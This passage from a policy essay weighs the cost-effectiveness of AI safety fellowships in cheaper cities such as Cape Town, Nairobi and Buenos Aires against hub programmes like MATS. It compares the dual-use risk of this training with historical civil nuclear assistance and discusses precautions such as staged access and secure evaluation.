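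Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple example. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. A student who succeeds works from year 2 to year 60 on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student is therefore worth 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

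With fuller assumptions, the model gave 340 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends and 19 for a summer course. Funding a talented scientist directly for a year scored 170. In the Center for AI Safety's companion study of professional programmes, a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference scored 29,000. One reader who inspected the code calculated that each guest was supposed to produce about half an extra research year, and found this surprising, with good reason. Most of the numbers in the student model were second-hand guesses made "following a short moment of thought".

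In this model, CAIS valued research 20% less for each year of delay, so a year of work eight years from now is worth about a sixth of a year of work today. Together with changes in productivity and people leaving AI, this discount cut the score for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 to 340. But it reduced the other student programmes' scores by broadly similar proportions, so the rankings changed much less than the scores.

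The relevance of the research matters most. CAIS found that a programme's estimated benefit could differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible opinions about which research is relevant. In its hypothetical example, a prize competition's score rose from 390 to 9,900 when CAIS moved it to a subject it considered ten times more relevant and trimmed the prize money.

Suppose a researcher in Nairobi tests chatbots for fraud in Kiswahili. A funder worried mainly about extinction might give that work a tenth of the relevance of adversarial robustness, while one worried about present harm might give it ten times the relevance. That hundredfold difference is far larger than the twofold gap between Cape Town's price and MATS's. The calculation therefore cannot settle the dispute over what AI safety research should cover, because each side's answer is one of the inputs. The model also assigns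 no value to the work of politicians, so it leaves out most of what a ministry gains from having someone who can understand a test result.

### What the price leaves out

Cape Town's budget has no line for mentors' time. Holton and Yagudin put the pay of a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at as much as $1 million a year including shares, or about $500 an hour. At that rate, two hours of mentoring a week for twelve weeks would cost $12,000 per fellow, and a cheaper location doesn't reduce this cost when the mentors live in California. If neither programme's price includes mentoring, adding it to both raises the share of Cape Town fellows who must enter the field from 40% to 49%.

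A funder who wants to build capacity in Africa, and not just add researchers anywhere in the world, has to divide the cost again by the share who stay. At the planned price, the whole Cape Town programme would have cost $205,000, or about $51,000 to $103,000 for each of its two to four African fellows, even if all of them enter the field and stay on the continent. The Buenos Aires scholarship, by contrast, pays each local student a total of $3,600, plus a computing budget.

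The formula also omits legitimacy, which nobody has credibly priced. A funder who values legitimacy could reasonably pay more for a researcher in Nairobi than for an equally able one in London.

### The case for cheaper hubs

The financial case for a hub in a cheaper city rests mainly on lower costs after training. Holton and Yagudin estimated that supporting a researcher through grants cost about $80,000 a year, and that technical staff at private organisations earned $200,000 to $300,000, not counting shares. If a researcher in Cape Town needed $40,000 a year less than one in London, the saving over five years would be $200,000, about ten times the planned cost of the fellowship.

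Cheaper hubs also let people who cannot afford London or San Francisco do the work, and give them colleagues, which online courses mostly do not. PIBBSS is paying $3,000 a month plus accommodation for its own Cape Town fellowship, the same as the earlier one, although it wants more experienced researchers. One organiser in the field guessed that online programmes offer better value than low-cost hubs, but that hubs can use more money. That seems right, since an online course needs few staff however many people join.

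Selectors are also bad at spotting the best people early, which favours more places at a lower price. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers on early impressions and again later. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgement, but it is a reason for caution about spending heavily on a few people who seem exceptional early on.

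### The case for concentrating money

The case for spending the money near the mentors is that a few exceptional people may do most of the good. Kidd reports that about 10% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni founded safety organisations or teams. If being in Berkeley makes fellows even slightly more likely to do so, it could be worth the extra $20,000 per fellowship. MATS has also kept finding mentors as it grows, with about 100 for the 120 fellows in a recent group, so it can still use more money.

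The field has a greater shortage of supervisors than of beginners. A donor with $200,000 for Cape Town might do more by paying a promising researcher there to supervise students for several years than by funding another ten short fellowships. This would look expensive per trainee at first, but it could eventually reduce the need for mentors abroad.

### How long capacity takes

Such a supervisor would need years to build a group, and some funders think there is little time. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, believes the next two to three years could be critical for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and argues that every MATS group matters.

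Degrees shows how slow the work can be. Its first research grants came eight years after its first discussions, and half of its first 60 papers didn't appear until seven years after that. At CAIS's discount of 20% a year, research that starts seven years from now is worth about a fifth as much as research today. Capacity that takes that long would have to cost about a fifth as much to be equally good value, and no plausible adjustment makes Cape Town that much cheaper than MATS.

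The discount is debatable, though. CAIS justified it mainly by arguing that researchers have unusual influence while a field is tiny, but AI safety has grown a lot since 2023. Some useful work also starts much sooner. Kenya's testers, for example, were marking answers in Kiswahili within months of their country joining the network of safety institutes. A funder who shares Kidd's timetable could copy Degrees and pay established researchers from other subjects to work on AI safety now. A funder who expects more time has a stronger reason to pay for doctorates and permanent jobs, which a three-month fellowship cannot replace.

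## Civil nuclear assistance and the spread of dangerous capabilities

A researcher who learns to test AI systems may later use the skill for something her funder never intended. Governments have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s, when the United States and other countries began to train foreign nuclear scientists and export reactors for peaceful use. Political scientists disagree about whether this help spread nuclear weapons, partly because they counted different kinds of help. Training a physicist differs from building a power station, and AI safety programmes mostly provide training.

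### The Atoms for Peace bargain

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons rely on much the same science and some of the same equipment. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. American officials recognised this overlap in a 1946 report on whether an international body could control atomic energy.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries get help with nuclear energy and research in return for not using it to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses safeguards, including inspections and records of nuclear material, to check that they comply. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article 4 guarantees their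 right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Suppliers tightened the rules after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civil use. In 1978 the United States began requiring safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied (Miller, 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same requirement in 1992. That year the IAEA concluded that North Korea, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1985, had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

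### Evidence that assistance spread the bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced a threat to their security. This held even for help that suppliers thought innocuous, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann wrote in *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, which summarises a later book, that states were "much more likely" to want and build nuclear weapons as they accumulated assistance.

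Civil nuclear assistance makes a later weapons programme cheaper. A government may accept a research reactor with no plans for a bomb, but if it faces a hostile neighbour fifteen years later, it already has laboratories and trained physicists. The United States, for example, supplied Iran with a research reactor, fuel and other equipment between 1957 and 1979, when the two countries were allies. Iran kept the equipment after the alliance ended, and between 1988 and 1992 it used the reactor in secret experiments on extracting plutonium. Training under civil agreements has also helped weapons programmes, as when the Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists and the United States trained South African ones.

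These examples are weak evidence of how often civil help leads to a bomb, because Fuhrmann picked countries already known for their weapons programmes. The statistics cover many more countries, but the cause could run the other way, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign as many cooperation agreements as it can. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated the finding with Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

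Other researchers found a risk in narrower kinds of help. According to Miller, Matthew Kroenig linked the spread of weapons to what he called sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a link between weapons programmes and IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use. This is awkward for the Atoms for Peace bargain because the agency that inspects countries was also giving some of them aid linked to weapons programmes. The finding does not imply that all technical aid, including training in nuclear medicine, is dangerous.

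### Miller's contrary finding

Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he checked whether a weapons programme began the following year. The answer depends on whether a country whose reactor is still under construction counts as having a nuclear power programme.

| What counts as a nuclear power programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme without one | Yearly chance with one |
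|---|---|---|
| A working power reactor | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| A power reactor working or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

These rates amount to only about 15 new weapons programmes over the period, so one country can change the result. The 0.17% comes from a single case, Argentina, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

Rich industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs, so the second row may overstate the risk from nuclear power. Once Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, countries with power programmes had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, which would raise a yearly chance of 0.20% to about 0.28%. He ran nine versions of the analysis and could not confidently distinguish the effect from zero in any of them. Seven pointed towards a slightly lower risk. With so few cases, though, the analysis could easily miss a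 modest increase.

Miller's explanation is that a power programme attracts attention and makes a country depend on foreign suppliers. To test the first part, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of assessments when the country had a power reactor, finished or not, and in 51.5% when it had none. They were not much more accurate overall about countries with reactors, because they overestimated those programmes far more often. But suspicion can also lead to sanctions. The United States imposed them in 29% of the years in which a country with a power programme was seeking weapons, and in 8.9% of such years for countries without one.

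Sweden started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, but it came to rely on American technology, and Washington could use that reliance to discourage a weapons programme. When Taiwanese officials discussed American pressure over their own nuclear work in 1977, most said Taiwan had to give way because it expected nuclear power to supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The pressure did not always work, and France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired weapons while they had energy programmes.

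Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those on research and training, while Miller counted power reactors and left out the smaller research and training reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power station. Miller says he was not testing whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons, since nobody can build a bomb without some.

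His finding is therefore not very reassuring about AI safety courses. A supplier can monitor a power station and stop delivering its fuel, but it cannot take back what a physicist has learned. In this respect, a fellowship in Nairobi or Buenos Aires is closer to the scientific training that worried Fuhrmann.

### Trainees who go into capabilities work

The simplest way for safety training to spread dangerous capability is through the trainees' later jobs. Capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, uses many of the same skills as technical safety research. In 2023, the Brazilian organiser who had worked on Condor Camp described meeting people from poorer countries who had become convinced that AI was dangerous, moved abroad for fellowships, and ended up doing capabilities research at AI companies. The organiser also described at least three conversations at a recent conference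 with people who wanted to build AI apps.

The organiser made clear that these are anecdotes. The account has no figures for how many people moved into capabilities work or stayed in safety, and the organiser added that the line between the two is often hard to draw. A better figure is that 80% of older MATS alumni work on safety, but the other 20% are not necessarily building more powerful models.

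The likely harm from any one programme is small. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have more than 11,000 employees between them, so if all ten fellows from Cape Town joined these companies' capabilities teams, they would add less than 0.1% to the workforce. One exceptional person could matter much more than that, but the organiser thought the most talented people would find opportunities abroad anyway. If so, the programme is less responsible for what they do next, whether they join a capabilities team or go into safety.

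Programmes could replace the anecdotes with data fairly easily. They already ask former participants where they work, and could also ask what they work on and publish the share doing capabilities research.

### Safety findings that improve models

The best-known example of safety research improving models comes from the hub cities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to make ChatGPT, whose success greatly increased competition between AI companies. The companies would probably have found another way to make chatbots follow instructions, so it is hard to say how much the safety researchers sped up AI development.

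Groups outside the hubs could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Kenyan testers found that, in Kiswahili, some models repeated the question or answered a different one. Fixing these faults would make a company's product safer and also more useful to customers in East Africa, and few people would object to that.

Research on testing agents is more sensitive. The short tests for self-copying that AI Safety South Africa has studied could help a government find out whether a model is dangerous, but a careless developer could also use them to learn which changes make its agents more capable. There is no sign that anyone has used the South African work this way, and a large company can design such tests itself. Nobody seems to have measured how much any safety group outside the hubs has contributed to more powerful models.

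### Governments that want to catch up

A government could also use safety as an argument for building its own powerful AI. Miller describes a nuclear version, in which a country cites its energy programme and its rights under Article 4 to justify equipment that could also make bomb material. Iran did so. An AI ministry might similarly argue that the country's citizens will be safe only with a national model, and then spend nearly all the money on making the model more capable.

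The Brazilian organiser expected many poorer countries to see AI policy mainly as a way to keep up, and pointed out that Brazilian presidents of both left and right have described environmental protection as a luxury for countries that are already rich. Safety advocates might win officials over by promising to help close the gap with the leading countries, but this could also feed the competition between the United States and China, since each would want to be the one that helped. As an example of a politician conflating safety with capability, the organiser cited Britain's prime minister, who argued in 2023 for a dramatic increase in British AI capability.

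One speech in London is poor evidence about what ministers do in Brasília or Nairobi. India is a more relevant case, because the same government programme funds both safety research and model building, and most of its computing subsidies have gone to building Indian models. But India had its own reasons to build them, and nothing suggests that safety researchers persuaded it to. LatamGPT went ahead without any known systematic safety tests. Where a government has already decided to build a model, local people who can test it seem more likely to reduce the danger than to add to it.

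### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI safety training transfers much less than Atoms for Peace did. The United States gave Iran a reactor and fuel. The Cape Town fellows received mentoring and a little computing power, far less than is needed to train a leading system. No company gave them the weights of an unreleased model, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy.

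Companies that publish their models' weights have already spread far more capability than any fellowship could. A criminal in any country can download the best of these open models, which are only some months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap with the most advanced systems is larger, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

This weakens the case for keeping training in a few cities but does not remove it. Someone who understands how safeguards fail can do more harm with a downloaded model than a beginner can. That skill becomes more dangerous as open models improve, and nobody can take it back once it has been taught. Some evaluation also requires hazardous knowledge, because a person judging whether a model has given useful help with a biological weapon has to know what useful help would look like.

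On the other hand, AI expertise, unlike bomb physics, is useful for defence. One essay on resilience to AI argues that poorer countries may take longer to recover from a cyberattack, such as one on a power grid, because they have fewer engineers who can repair the damage. The essay presents this argument as tentative, but it seems right. Even if nobody in Kenya understands how AI systems help attackers, criminals abroad can still use those systems against Kenyans.

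The nuclear research is most useful as a reason to treat different kinds of help differently. Sensitive assistance and aid on the fuel cycle are a small part of nuclear cooperation. The corresponding part of AI safety research is mainly testing whether AI models can help with weapons and serious cyberattacks, along with work on methods for defeating safeguards. Most of the work in Cape Town, Nairobi and Buenos Aires is on other subjects. A course on liability law or hateful text in Portuguese, for example, needs hardly any precautions.

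### What precautions cost an outside group

The easiest precaution is to choose safer topics. A new group can work on languages, government purchasing or the inner workings of small models, and leave weapons research to institutes with secure facilities. This costs no money, but it keeps the group out of subjects that many funders consider most important, and it may lose contracts like the one AI Safety South Africa has with Britain. It can also waste local knowledge. Southeast Asian researchers know a lot about how scam centres operate, and a blanket ban on cyber research would stop them from using that knowledge. A better rule would let them describe the crimes and measure how reliably models refuse to help, while a partner with secure facilities handled anything that could improve an attack.

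For more dangerous subjects, a group can keep the questions and the models' answers on a secure system, let only a few people see them, and publish only the scores. Sometimes it can use harmless questions that require similar skills instead. Someone has to run the secure system and check who uses it. At the salaries in the Buenos Aires hub's 2026 appeal, one full-time post would cost about $36,000 a year, as much as the stipends for ten of its six-month scholarships. Secrecy also leaves young researchers with fewer publications, which they need more than their colleagues in Berkeley do if nobody at the main organisations knows them. And officials who see only a score have to trust it, unless one of their own experts can inspect the test.

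Under staged access, researchers earn sensitive work gradually. A researcher might begin with open models and harmless tests, and receive restricted material after a year of supervised work. Eventually a company might let her test a model before its release. The company can end access if someone misuses it, which restores some of the control that nuclear suppliers had over fuel, but it cannot erase what she has learned. A three-month fellowship ends before the first stage does, and if promotion depends on a reference from someone in London or San Francisco, the scheme will favour people who have already been there. Universities in Cape Town or Buenos Aires could supervise the early stages and vouch for their own staff, if the companies agreed to accept their word.

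A group that depends on a company for access may also fear losing that access if it publishes embarrassing results, whether or not the company would withdraw it. A written agreement could allow the company to withdraw access only for security breaches and give the group a right to appeal to someone outside the company.

Whatever the rules are, they should be the same everywhere. Many poorer countries already feel they bear an unfair share of the burden of global security, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to its other members. If a tester in Nairobi needed a background check and a locked room to see material that a new employee in Berkeley could open on a laptop, African officials would have good reason to think the rules were meant to protect a technological lead.
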